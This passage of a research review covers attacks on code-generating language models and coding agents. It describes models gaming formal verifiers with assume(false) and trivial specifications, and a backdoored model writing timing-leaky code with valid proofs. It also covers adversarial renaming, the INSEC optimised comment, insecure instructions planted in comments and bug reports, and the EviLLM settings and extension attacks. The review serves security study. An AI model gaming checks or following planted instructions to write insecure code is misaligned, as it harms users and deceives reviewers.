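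A model can also disable the checker. Dafny and Verus let programmers write `assume(false)` while they are still working on a proof. Anything follows from a false assumption, so the checker accepts whatever comes next. Lean has a similar placeholder called `sorry`. Bursuc and colleagues rejected solutions that used these commands and prevented models from editing the specification. They also checked whether any model had opened a comment before the specification and closed it afterwards, which would make the checker ignore everything in between, but none had.

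Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, show how such shortcuts can spread. Their system used Llama 3.1 70B to translate Dafny programs into Verus, including the specifications, and then gave the model its own successful translations as examples for the next round. They used three filters to remove bad translations:

- A text search looked for commands such as `assume(false)`.
- A language model compared each translation with the original program.
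- Another language model tried to satisfy the new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If the checker accepted the trivial program, the system discarded the specification.

When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the filters, one early translation used `assume(false)`, the model copied it in later rounds, and soon nearly every translation contained it. After they blocked that command, the model began using trivial specifications and a setting that permits infinite loops. A program that never finishes never returns a wrong answer, so it can satisfy any postcondition if no proof of termination is required.

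The last filter would have caught the sorting specification above, but a specification that rejects the trivial programs may still have a subtler gap that an attacker could find. The filter that compares translations depends on a language model's judgement, so it provides no guarantee either.

A good specification can be stronger than a test suite, though. A specification of the database lookup could require that, for every possible text in the email box, the function returns exactly the rows with that email. The unsafe version violates this, so the functional requirement would rule out the injection without a separate security requirement. But somebody would first have to formally describe how the database interprets a query, and any mistake in that description would carry over to the proof.

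### Time, secrets and side effects

A complete specification of a program's output does not restrict how the program computes it. In *AxDafny* (2026), a coding agent wrote verified Dafny programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competitive programming problems. When the researchers translated these programs into Python and ran them on the original tests, only 6 passed, while 44 exceeded the time limit and 2 exceeded the memory limit. Python is slow and automatic translation adds overhead, so these results probably exaggerate how inefficient the algorithms were. But the specifications did not require the programs to be fast, and an attacker could use a correct but slow program to overload a service.

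Running time can also reveal secrets. A function that compares a four-digit PIN with the correct one and stops at the first wrong digit always returns the right answer, so it meets the obvious specification. But an attacker who can measure its running time precisely can find the digits one at a time, in at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000. An ordinary postcondition can't rule out this leak because it describes a single run, and the rule has to compare running times for different PINs.

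Dafny can limit which objects in memory a method changes, but side effects on files, networks and databases happen outside the program. For these, the checker relies on specifications of the functions that cause them, and it usually assumes those specifications are correct. If the specification of a delete function mentions the folder but not its subfolders, a program can pass verification and still delete files that its user wanted to keep. The vericoding benchmarks largely avoid this problem because their tasks are mostly self-contained functions that compute a value.

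A model with a backdoor could exploit any of these omissions. When its trigger appears, it could write the PIN check that leaks digits, along with a valid proof that the check returns the right answer. Coding agents are even harder to verify because they also run commands that do things like install a package or change a server's settings, and few of those commands have a formal specification.

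## Experiments with changes that preserve meaning

Proofs and certificates cover few of the models and programs in use, so most evidence about robustness comes from experiments. Researchers alter a request or the code around it without changing the meaning, then check whether the model's output gets worse. Early experiments of this kind attacked networks that read programs, and their methods carried over only partly to models that write them.

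### Finding a name with gradients

When Yefet and colleagues made code2vec label a sorting routine "contains", they did not find the variable name "ttypes" by guessing. Training a network relies on the gradient, which gives the direction in which each parameter should move to reduce the error. Their attack keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient for the input instead. It represents a variable's name as a list v with one entry for every name in the vocabulary, 1 for the current name and 0 for all others, and takes a step

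v′ = v − η∇J(v)

Here η is the step size, and J is the network's error when the attacker's chosen wrong label is treated as correct. The largest entry in v′ corresponds to the most promising new name. The attack renames the variable, runs the network again and repeats the step if the label has not changed.

If any wrong label will do, the attack steps away from the correct label instead. This made code2vec mislabel 94% of the Java methods it had labelled correctly, compared with 66% for random names with the same number of tries. The gap was wider for a network that fills a blank in a C# program with one of a few possible variables. The attack succeeded 42% of the time on that network, and random names succeeded 4% of the time. In one example, renaming a variable in a different method to "scsqbhj" made the network choose `SourceType` instead of `DestinationType`, so the program still compiled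 but had a bug. Of these early attacks, the one on the C# network comes closest to code generation, because the network's output was part of a program.

A simple defence found the variable name that fitted the rest of the code worst and replaced it with a placeholder. This reduced the attack's success rate on code2vec from 94% to 26%, and lowered the model's score on unaltered code by only about 2%. But Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about the defence. An attacker who did could limit the search to names that fit the code.

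### Sequences of changes

In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020), Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues let the attacker combine changes, such as renaming a parameter, adding a print statement and wrapping the code in an error handler. With eight types of change there are 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences of five, and most changes also need a name or a piece of text. The attack therefore applies a sequence with holes where names or text are needed, then uses gradients to fill them.

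The same attack can produce training examples. Ordinary training looks for parameters w that make the average error L small. Adversarial training makes the error small on the worst altered version of each example, so it minimises the average of

max L(w, q(x), y) over all allowed sequences q

where x is a program and y its correct label. Trying every long sequence during training would take far too long, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained on single changes. The task was to predict a function's name from its body, with a score from 0 to 100. On Python code, an ordinarily trained network fell from 28.9 to 16.2 under attack, while an adversarially trained one fell from 36.2 to 32.2.

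Adversarial training on single changes also helped against five changes at once, raising the score under that attack on Java code from 9.8 to 29.7. But code2seq, a network that reads a program as paths through its syntax tree, gained much less. Its score under attack on the same Python code rose from 21.0 to 23.8, perhaps because one change to a program alters many paths.

Work on models that write programs came later. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that most robustness research on text and code concerned classification. *CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) listed many attacks on models that detect vulnerabilities, recognise duplicate code or summarise functions, but no training method designed to make code generation more robust. So fairly little of the large literature on adversarial examples for code concerns generated programs.

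### Early attacks on program synthesisers

*On Adversarial Robustness of Synthetic Code Generation* (Anand, Kayal and Singh, 2021) is an exception. It describes attacks on systems that turn short English descriptions into programs in a small Lisp-like language. The main target was SketchAdapt, which solved 95.8% of the unaltered test problems. The table gives SketchAdapt's error rates for five kinds of change, before and after training on a larger set of more varied descriptions.

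| Change to the description | Should the program change? | Wrong programs | Wrong after varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Remove redundant words | No | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| Replace a word with a synonym | No | 5.7% | 4.4% |
| Turn active sentences into passive ones | No | 70.2% | 19.6% |
| Use a different variable name | Yes | 48.0% | 41.5% |
| Swap two variable names | Yes | 70.0% | 67.9% |

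Removing words and substituting synonyms had little effect, but the "passive" changes did matter. The published example of a "passive" change only moves a clause, turning "Given a number a, your task is to compute a factorial" into "Your task is to compute a factorial, given a number a".

The two kinds of change to variable names do not preserve meaning, since they also change the correct program. The systems failed on these by keeping their old answer. When asked for the length of string b instead of string a, one system still wrote a program that returned the length of a. Anand and colleagues blame the training data, which came from a program that used few variable names and put them in alphabetical order. The additional training on about 63,000 varied descriptions fixed most of the errors from sentence order but few of those from variable names.

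### ReCode's worst-case measure

ReCode applies more than 30 kinds of change to requests for Python functions. Some alter the English description, with typing errors, synonyms or a translation into German and back. Others alter the function's name, or the layout and syntax of a half-written function that the model has to complete. For each kind of random change, ReCode makes s versions x₁ to x_s of every request, normally five, and asks the model f for a program for each. The robust pass rate is

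the share of tasks for which f(x₁), …, f(x_s) all pass the tests

A single failure among the five versions therefore counts as failure on the task. In a 2022 test, a CodeGen model with 2 billion parameters solved 38 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, a pass rate of 0.232. After ReCode swapped neighbouring letters in the descriptions, the model solved all five versions of 26 tasks, a robust pass rate of 0.159. The relative drop is (38 − 26) / 38, or 31.6%. This figure is only of historical interest, because current models are much more capable.

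The 31.6% drop counts a task as failed if any of its five misspelt versions fails, so the failure rate for a single misspelt request can be much lower. If each version of a solvable task failed independently with a probability of 7.3%, all five would pass 0.927⁵ = 68% of the time, and the measured drop would be about 32%. The measure is more relevant to an attacker who can try five versions than to a developer who types one request.

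Under this measure, a single faulty rewording can also make the model fail a whole task if it leads to a wrong program. In 90% of a sample of paired original and altered requests, most of the people who compared them judged the meaning exactly preserved. If the other 10% were spread at random, 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of tasks would have a changed meaning in at least one of their five versions. In one case, ReCode turned a request for words "at least 4 characters long in a string" into one for words that "equal at least 4 character long in a chain". Many such errors probably don't lead to a wrong program.

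Changes to half-written code caused the largest drops, almost entirely because of inserted code that never runs. On MBPP, inserting such code reduced the pass rate of a CodeGen model with 16 billion parameters from 57.1% to 5.5%. Giving the most common variable another plausible name reduced it only to 51.1%. In one published failure, the inserted code was a loop at the end of the prompt, where the model had to continue. The model may have treated the loop as unfinished work, in which case part of the drop reflects where the code was inserted.

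### Training on altered code

CodeFort starts from a difference between reading code and writing it. If someone renames a variable from `i` to `b`, a classifier should give the same label. But a model completing a half-written function has to use `b` in its own lines, because repeating its earlier answer would give a program that doesn't run. The output should also have changed to match when Anand and colleagues renamed variables.

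Zhang and colleagues trained CodeGen models on a mixture of original and altered code. They excluded typing errors and useless code from the loss so that the models would learn to handle such text without learning to write it. They also penalised a model when its predictions for the original and altered code differed at places the changes had not touched.

With ten versions per task, the robust pass rate averaged 21.7% across three model sizes, compared with 14.8% for the same models after further training on unaltered code. For changes to syntax, the relative drop shrank from 95% to 55%. Just adding altered examples to the training data gave an average of 20.5%, so the more elaborate techniques contributed little. The largest model's pass rate on unaltered tasks fell slightly, from 47.3% to 45.5%. The training used the same kinds of change as the test, so the gains may not extend to other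 kinds.

### Predicting what a program does

Newer models solve nearly all of the short tasks in these benchmarks, but a model with a near-perfect score can still be fragile. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tests models on CRUXEval, a benchmark in which a model has to predict the exact output of a short Python function. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 99% of the original questions right. Rewriting the functions without changing their behaviour reduced its accuracy to about 76%, and so did only replacing the variable names with common but irrelevant ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 99% on the original questions, but it still scored 96% after the rewrites and 98% after the renaming.

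Spiess and colleagues also kept the functions the same but gave each one ten new inputs. GPT-5.2 predicted 80% of the new outputs correctly, and got all ten right for 56% of the functions. That share would have been about 10% if its errors had been independent, so the errors were concentrated in certain functions. Gemini 3 Pro got all ten right for 97% of the functions. When a new input made the function crash, GPT-5.2 predicted the right error 15% of the time, compared with 49% for Gemini 3 Pro.

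This doesn't seem to be a general limit of current models, since GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older OpenAI model, barely lost accuracy on new inputs (96.8% to 96.6%). Spiess and colleagues ran the models at their default settings, which may let some reason for longer than others before answering. GPT-5.2 may also have seen the original questions during training. Either could explain the results. A user can change the settings, but if GPT-5.2 memorised the questions, its original score was not a valid measure of its ability.

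Training a model to reason before it answers clearly improves accuracy. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 answered 68% of the original questions correctly, compared with 37% for the ordinary version. The reasoning version's accuracy still fell by 6 to 7 percentage points when the code was rewritten or its variables were renamed. Predicting a program's output is also a different task from writing a program, although a model that fixes bugs has to do some of both.

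### Coding agents in rewritten repositories

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *A Jagged Frontier* by giving coding agents real bugs and feature requests in rewritten repositories. They took 54 issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks built from real software projects. An agent solved an issue if its edit passed the tests for the requested change and broke no tests that had passed before. The researchers ran Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in each of two scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and working loop, for a total of 16 configurations across the two benchmarks. In mini-SWE-agent, one agent works through a command line, while in OpenCode an agent has many tools and can pass work to other agents.

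The researchers wrote 14 transformations. Some resemble ordinary editing, such as swapping the two branches of a condition. Others are deliberately awkward, such as splitting a string into two joined pieces so that a search no longer finds it. Two add decoys, useless lines or methods that contain words from the issue and so turn up when the agent searches for them. For each altered repository, a program picked three transformations at random and applied them at random places, always including the files that the reference solution edits. The changes typically touched about 7% of the lines of code.

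To check that the transformations preserved behaviour, Mahmud and colleagues applied each one everywhere it fitted in three large projects and ran more than 40,000 tests. Every test gave the same result as before, which is good evidence but not a proof.

### Separating the change from chance

An agent can solve an issue in one run and fail in another. Suppose an agent solves an issue 80% of the time and the rewriting has no effect. A single run on each version would still show a success followed by a failure 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time, which could easily be mistaken for a successful attack. Mahmud and colleagues therefore ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 altered versions. This came to 2,160 runs for each combination of model and scaffold, or 17,280 in total.

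Running each altered version only once may seem careless, but it is the best use of a fixed budget for estimating the average effect. Let σ² be the variance in the agent's chance of success between versions, ν the average variance between runs on the same version, R the number of runs and K the number of runs per version. The variance of the estimated success rate is

(Kσ² + ν) / R

For a fixed total number of runs R, the standard error grows with K, the number of runs per version. For example, suppose R = 20, the variance between versions is σ² = 0.04, and the variance between runs of the same version is ν = 0.12. Twenty versions with one run each give a standard error of 8.9 percentage points, while four versions with five runs each give 12.6. The error is larger with fewer versions because repeated runs of the same version don't average out the differences between versions.

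With 20 runs per condition, only a change of roughly 25 points on a single issue stands out from chance. Of the 432 combinations of issue, model and scaffold, 14 showed a statistically significant change at the 95% level, while chance alone could produce up to about 22. The averages over all issues are much more reliable.

### How much the agents lost

The average success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and the fall was statistically significant in 6. Chance would produce fewer than one significant fall in 16, so the effect is real, but it is small, averaging about 2.2 percentage points over all configurations.

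| Benchmark | Scaffold | Solved in original repositories | Average drop (points) | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | 89.1% | 1.3 | MiniMax (2.7) |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.2% | 1.9 | Qwen (5.5) |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 76.4% | 1.9 | Claude Opus (6.7) |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.3% | 3.7 | Kimi (4.2) |

A different model lost the most in each row. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost only 0.2 points with mini-SWE-agent, the smallest drop of the four models, but 5.5 with OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus had the largest drop in the study with one scaffold and the smallest of the four models with the other. Some of these changes in order are probably noise, since many of the drops are only a few points apart, but a robustness score measured with one scaffold is still a poor guide to robustness with another. In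 the ranking by success rate, only two models 0.2 points apart swapped places, so an ordinary leaderboard would not reveal the effect.

The 6.7-point drop is likely to be somewhat overestimated, because it is the largest of 16 noisy estimates. Three of the 26 issues account for about two thirds of it. The significance tests treat the 54 issues as fixed, so they do not show what would happen on other projects. Mahmud and colleagues chose issues that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved at least once, so the agents' scores had more room to fall than to rise.

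Mahmud and colleagues found a more consistent effect on cost. Among successful runs, cost rose in all eight configurations on SWE-bench Verified, by between 4.0% and 22.9%. The number of steps never rose by more than 9.9%, so the increase came mostly from a higher cost per step. On SWE-bench Pro, cost rose by 9% to 13% with OpenCode and hardly changed with mini-SWE-agent. Part of the increase may come from longer files, since most of the transformations add code and everything the agent reads adds to the cost.

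The researchers also read 20 runs closely. In one, decoys cluttered Claude Opus's search results and led it away from the relevant code. In another, Kimi wrongly blamed a failing test on a split piece of text rather than on its own edit, and submitted a faulty solution. Some agents noticed the rewriting. MiniMax found it in the project's change history and restored the original code before finishing its edit. Agents did this so often in early trials that the researchers limited the number of decoys. The results therefore apply to rewriting mild enough for agents to accept as ordinary code.

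### Why random changes understate an attack

Mahmud and colleagues chose their changes at random, without using the agent's results to look for worse ones. They describe the resulting drops as lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker can choose the most damaging version, which does at least as much harm as the average one. Suppose 1 version in 20 always makes an agent fail and the other 19 have no effect. For an agent that otherwise always succeeds, the average drop is 5 points, but an attacker who finds the bad version causes a drop of 100. The design with one run per version can't identify the bad version, because a single failure may also be due to chance.

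Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested older networks and found that, for most transformations, names chosen with gradients lowered the score 2 to 15 times as much as random names did. For example, wrapping a function in an error handler lowered one network's score by 2.5 points with a random name and by 9.4 with a chosen one. But those networks were small and were tested on short functions, so the ratio may be quite different for a coding agent.

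Computing gradients also requires access to the model's parameters, which companies that offer models only as a service don't provide. An attacker could train a substitute model and attack that instead, but Yefet and colleagues found little evidence that their adversarial examples worked on other networks. Otherwise, the attacker has to try many versions and keep the one on which the model does worst. With an agent, each trial is a full run of many steps, and each version needs several runs to tell whether the version or chance caused a failure.

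It is also unclear who would mount such an attack, because someone who can rewrite a company's repository can usually plant a bug without relying on an agent's mistake. For most users, the average drop is therefore more relevant than the worst case, because it indicates how an agent copes with unfamiliar coding styles. The worst case matters more when outsiders can contribute code that an agent will later read.

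## Experiments with attacks that aim for insecure code

Rewriting a repository mostly made coding agents fail in ways that the project's tests could catch. An attacker gains more from a program that passes those tests but has a security flaw. Agents also write such programs when nobody is attacking them, so the effect of an attack is the difference between how often they do so with and without it.

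### Insecure code without an attacker

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured the baseline on 450 tasks in seven programming languages. They made three tasks from each of 150 known vulnerabilities, most of them in public software. The agent had to rewrite the vulnerable function, the whole file around it or a large part of the project. The instructions said what the code should do but never mentioned security. Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. The others scored between 16.4% and 24.7%.

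The agents never saw the tests. When an agent finished, the grading software copied its code into a fresh container, built the project and ran two test suites. The functional suite used the program as its owner intended. The security suite attacked the running program and checked whether the attack succeeded. Security experts rewrote many of these tests because the originals often searched the source text, so a program could pass by containing certain comments. They kept a pair of suites only if the old vulnerable code passed the functional suite and failed the security suite, and the repaired code passed both. A failed security test is therefore strong evidence of a flaw, but a program that passes has only resisted the known attacks, so the true share of secure programs may be lower than the share that passed.

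In one task, an agent running Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that imports archives of YAML files, a common text format for settings. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug they revealed. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used the YAML library's default parser, which lets an uploaded file specify what kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the same library's restricted parser and passed all the tests.

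The agents did best on memory errors, where 34.3% of attempts were functional and secure. They did worst, at 0.7%, where security meant deciding which data to withhold. A bounds check is part of writing code well, but a specification that lists only functions leaves out who should be allowed to see which data.

Adding one sentence that asked for secure code helped three of the four models that Wu and colleagues retested:

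| Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Functional, with reminder | Functional and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

So part of the baseline reflects what the user forgot to ask for. Most tasks still ended without a secure solution.

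Every task is set at a point in the code where a programmer once made a security mistake, and among public vulnerabilities Wu and colleagues favoured those with large fixes in large projects, so these rates do not describe ordinary programming. About 72% of GPT-5.6-Sol's working programs failed a security test here, compared with 29.2% for the much weaker models in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*. The choice of tasks probably explains most of that difference.

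*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark first released in December 2025, found the same gap. It studied vibe coding, in which a user describes the software in plain language and barely looks at the code. Its 186 tasks came from repaired vulnerabilities in Python projects. SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet had the best functional rate, 57.0%, but only 11.8% of its solutions were also secure, even with a general reminder about security. Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid raised this to 15.1% and lowered the functional rate to 55.4%. When the agent had to work out the likely weaknesses itself, the functional rate fell by seven points. The reminder given to the newer models in the table barely lowered their functional rates, so the conflict between function and security may be easing.

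*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) found that three models were generally overconfident about the security of their own code, so asking a model how sure it is, though easy, may not be a reliable safeguard.

### Why the program must still work

An attack on a classifier succeeds as soon as the label is wrong. An attacker who wants insecure code needs the program to behave correctly wherever the user is likely to check. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) states this as an optimisation problem. If y′ is the program that the model writes for an altered request x′, the attacker looks for the x′ that

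maximises V(y′), subject to y′ passing every test in T

Here T is the project's test suite, and V measures how closely the program's behaviour on an input the attacker chooses matches what the attacker wants. The unsafe database lookup meets this aim when T contains only ordinary email addresses.

Requiring the insecure program to still work makes the attack harder, because most ways of damaging a program also break it visibly. But a user who sees the tests pass has little reason to reject the program. Experiments should therefore measure success as the share of programs that both work and contain the flaw, though not all of them report this figure.

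### INSEC: one comment for every request

*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler et al., 2025) presents INSEC, an attack on tools that complete code in an editor. INSEC adds one short comment above the line that the model has to complete. The attacker sees only the model's outputs, not its parameters or token probabilities. The attacker computes the comment once and inserts it into every request.

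INSEC's comment has to work on code that the attacker has never seen, without disturbing requests unrelated to security. In a jailbreak, by contrast, a user who wants a model to break its rules can search for a new prompt each time, however strange it looks.

The search resembles breeding:

1. Start with a pool of candidate comments, some random and some built from the differences between secure and insecure solutions.
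2. Replace random tokens in each candidate.
3. Have the model complete a set of training tasks with each comment in place, and count how many completions are vulnerable.
4. Keep the best 20 candidates and repeat.

The attacker ends the search by picking the candidate that performs best on a separate set of tasks. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, an older OpenAI model, the search cost at most $5.80 for each type of weakness.

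Jenko and colleagues tested INSEC on 16 types of weakness in five languages. It raised the share of vulnerable completions from GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct from 22% to 73%, with almost no loss of functionality. On smaller open models, the loss reached 22%. Comments optimised for two of those models also worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, raising its vulnerable share to 55% and 59%. Yefet and colleagues had found little transfer between networks that read code. The difference may be because a comment can work as an instruction, which many models follow, whereas an odd variable name exploits the quirks of one network.

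Jenko and colleagues measured the two parts of the attacker's aim on different programs. They used CodeQL, a static analyser, to check the security-critical completions for vulnerabilities, and ran functional tests on separate tasks based on HumanEval. The results show that the comment does little harm to ordinary requests, which keeps the attack hidden, but they do not show how many of the vulnerable completions worked. The models are also several generations old, and they left coding agents to future work. Within one family of models, the larger versions kept more of their functionality under attack, which suggests that greater capability alone does not protect a model.

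### Instructions in comments and bug reports

An attacker does not need to optimise a comment if the model will follow it anyway. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) gave ten open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion parameters 700 unfinished web request handlers, each with a comment that described an insecure way to finish it. The four base models, which had no training in following instructions, wrote vulnerable code in 86.5% of cases on average, and the six instruction-tuned models did so in 84.5%. On ordinary coding tasks, the rates were between 1.7% and 5.1%. In three pairs of models that differed only in their later training, instruction tuning lowered the rate by 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points, so the tendency to follow such comments does not come from instruction tuning.

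The difference between 85% and a few percent greatly exaggerates the effect of the comment. In the attacked tasks, a visitor's input always reached a sensitive operation, while most of the ordinary tasks offered little opportunity for a vulnerability. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a fair comparison would change only the comment. The prompt also told the model to complete every part that a comment marked as unfinished, so a model that followed the comment was also following the user's instructions. The comments stated their insecure aim plainly, which an attacker trying to escape notice would avoid. The experiment is good evidence that small models follow insecure instructions, but much weaker evidence of how often a hidden comment would make a model write insecure code when a developer's request is innocent. It included no closed or frontier models.

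In *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators*, Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026) also used comments, documentation and variable names to steer models. Across 2,800 runs, the share of vulnerable outputs rose from 3.5% to 37.4%, but all four models were old: CodeT5+, CodeLlama, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.

Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, tested newer models and checked whether the same program both worked and was insecure. Their attacker can only file a bug report. They took 150 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified and wrote five false reports for each. Every report described the real bug but also asked for extra code that contained a weakness. With GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R, the agent's patch fixed the bug, passed the tests and contained the intended weakness in 51.7% of cases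 on average. The researchers also ran the patched programs to confirm that they could trigger the planted behaviour.

This experiment comes closest of these to the formal aim, but many of the planted weaknesses would be hard to exploit without further access. The planted code takes its input from environment variables, which are settings on the computer that runs the program, and somebody who can only file bug reports usually can't change those. Any reviewer who compared the patch with the original bug would also find code unrelated to it.

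### Defences that train or steer the model

Researchers have tried to make models write secure code by default. Constrained decoding is one approach, and three others became standard points of comparison:

- SVEN leaves the model's parameters alone and learns a short series of vectors, which it places before the prompt to push the output towards secure code. A second series pushes towards vulnerable code, for testing.
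- SafeCoder trains the model further on 465 security examples mixed with general instructions. It changes the model through small added sets of parameters.
- PromSec works through the prompt. A model writes a program, a static analyser looks for weaknesses, and a second network repairs a graph of the program. PromSec then derives a better prompt from the repaired code and repeats the cycle until the analyser finds nothing or the attempts run out.

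Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (January 2026) audited SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* They first scored each method with its original measure and found that altered prompts did modest damage. SVEN's security rate on one model fell by about 13 percentage points from 93.7%, and SafeCoder's fell from 89.0% to 80.6%. PromSec's rose from 88% to as much as 98%, but that rise was suspicious because the score came from the same kind of static analyser that PromSec uses to decide when to stop.

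They then used a benchmark of Python tasks whose tests check function and security together. One attack reversed security advice in the comments, for example by replacing a request to validate inputs with one to disable validation. Another rewrote comments as a beginner's informal questions. The last three columns of the table give the share of requested programs that passed the tests.

| Defence | Rated secure by CodeQL, no attack | No attack | Reversed advice | Beginner's questions |
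|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Tessa and colleagues conclude that static analysers overstated security by 7 to 21 times, which is the share of programs CodeQL rated secure divided by the share that passed the tests. This is a harsh comparison because CodeQL never checks whether a program works, and between 37% and 60% of the requested programs did not run correctly. The abstract describes these percentages as shares of the "secure" programs, but the results give them as shares of all programs requested.

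A more serious problem is that the headline rate of functional and secure programs under attack, 3% to 17%, exceeds the share of programs that passed the tests. This happens for every defence, with and without an attack. It should be impossible, because the rate should count only programs that passed the tests and also satisfied CodeQL, the analyser Bandit and GPT-4o acting as a judge. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the rate almost exactly matches GPT-4o's verdicts, so it probably left out the tests. The shares in the table are safer to rely on, and they are even lower.

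SVEN and SafeCoder produced very little working, secure code even before they were attacked, so the attacks caused little of their poor performance. Much of the problem was their weak base models. SVEN used CodeGen models with at most 6 billion parameters, the largest of which solved 18.6% of HumanEval tasks on the first try without SVEN and 16.9% with it. SafeCoder used CodeLlama-7B, and PromSec used GPT-3.5-Turbo. The audit therefore gives no estimate for current models, which usually write working code.

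PromSec's failures may be more relevant to newer systems. In one task, it had to write a function that creates an encryption key with a strong method, but it produced a short script that created the key correctly and no longer contained the function, so every test failed. In another case, it changed how the program read its input and the program crashed, yet the two analysers and GPT-4o rated it secure. Any system that revises code until an analyser reports no problems can break its functionality in this way, whatever model it uses, unless the loop includes functional tests.

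### What static analysers miss

A static analyser can also miss vulnerabilities in working code. In the experiment with false bug reports, Semgrep flagged 32% to 40% of the patches that passed the tests and contained the planted weakness, and Bandit flagged 10% to 13%. Trad and colleagues improved detection by also having language models judge the reports and the patches, but the combination still misclassified about a third of cases. Munir and colleagues found that Bandit caught 21.4% of their vulnerable programs, a tool that follows untrusted input through the code caught 32.1%, and a small language model caught 71.0%. All three together missed about a fifth. The true share missed is probably higher, because the researchers used the same tools to help decide which programs counted as vulnerable.

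CodeQL did far better in the INSEC experiment, where a manual check found it 98% accurate. Jenko and colleagues knew which weakness each task could produce and ran a query written for it. A company scanning new code doesn't know which weakness to look for, and an attacker can choose one that the company's scanner handles badly. Static analysis can therefore measure results accurately in an experiment but still protect poorly against an attack. For the same reason, running real attacks, as Wu and colleagues did, gives more trustworthy rates, though someone must write an attack for every task.

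### Is the attacker realistic?

A common objection to this research is that nobody would attack this way, since people rarely gain by sabotaging their own requests. INSEC's victim is someone other than the attacker, but the attack relies on something like a malicious editor plug-in. Such a plug-in can run commands on the developer's computer, so an attacker could use it to steal files or edit the source code directly.

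Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) share part of this objection in *Beware EviLLM*. They call it unconventional to assume that the user is the attacker or that the model is malicious, and instead assume the attacker is an ordinary cybercriminal. In one version of their attack, EviLLM, the criminal uses a stolen password to add standing instructions to a victim's ChatGPT settings, and these apply to every conversation. As of June 2025, ChatGPT sent no alert when these instructions changed. In the other version, a malicious browser extension replaces the code the victim copies from ChatGPT with insecure code from the criminal's own model. Criminals already trade stolen passwords in bulk, and one earlier campaign of compromised extensions reached at least 3.2 million users.

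Ryu and colleagues then tested whether people would notice. They gave programming tasks to 21 volunteers, mostly graduate students with security training. Seven of the 8 participants with the altered settings submitted programs containing both planted flaws, as did 10 of the 13 with the extension. One participant noticed something odd and submitted clean code, but thought it was text the previous participant had left on the clipboard. The groups were small, so the true rates could be anywhere from just under half to nearly everyone. The participants also used GPT-4o and copied code from a web page into an editor, whereas many developers now let agents edit their files directly.

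The reply shows that a third party could profit from insecure code without controlling the victim's whole computer. It also makes the problem less about the model. An alert about changed settings would expose the password attack, and making ChatGPT more robust would not stop an extension that replaces the code after ChatGPT generates it.

An outsider can attack a project by contributing code to it, without a password or an extension, and recent agents seem more exposed to this route. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects and changed only the security of similar code elsewhere in the repository. The agents ran Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3. On average, their share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was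 insecure. When agents wrote new web applications beside unrelated insecure ones, the share of programs that were both correct and secure was only 3.4 points lower than with no neighbouring applications.

Sun and colleagues note that an attacker who planted vulnerable code could exploit the same habit, though they did not simulate one. Such an attack would need no hidden instruction, and a filter that looks for suspicious comments would find nothing. When asked to review their own vulnerable solutions, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. The agents therefore had much of the knowledge needed to avoid the flaws, and a separate review before accepting the code could catch many of them.

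## Experiments with poisoned training data

Vulnerable code in a repository influences an agent only while the agent works there, but if an attacker gets such code into a model's training data, it can influence everyone who uses the model. In *Security of Language Models for Code*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) reviewed 67 papers and distinguished adversarial examples, which exploit weaknesses the model already has, from poisoning, which creates new ones.

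### From a chosen label to a working program

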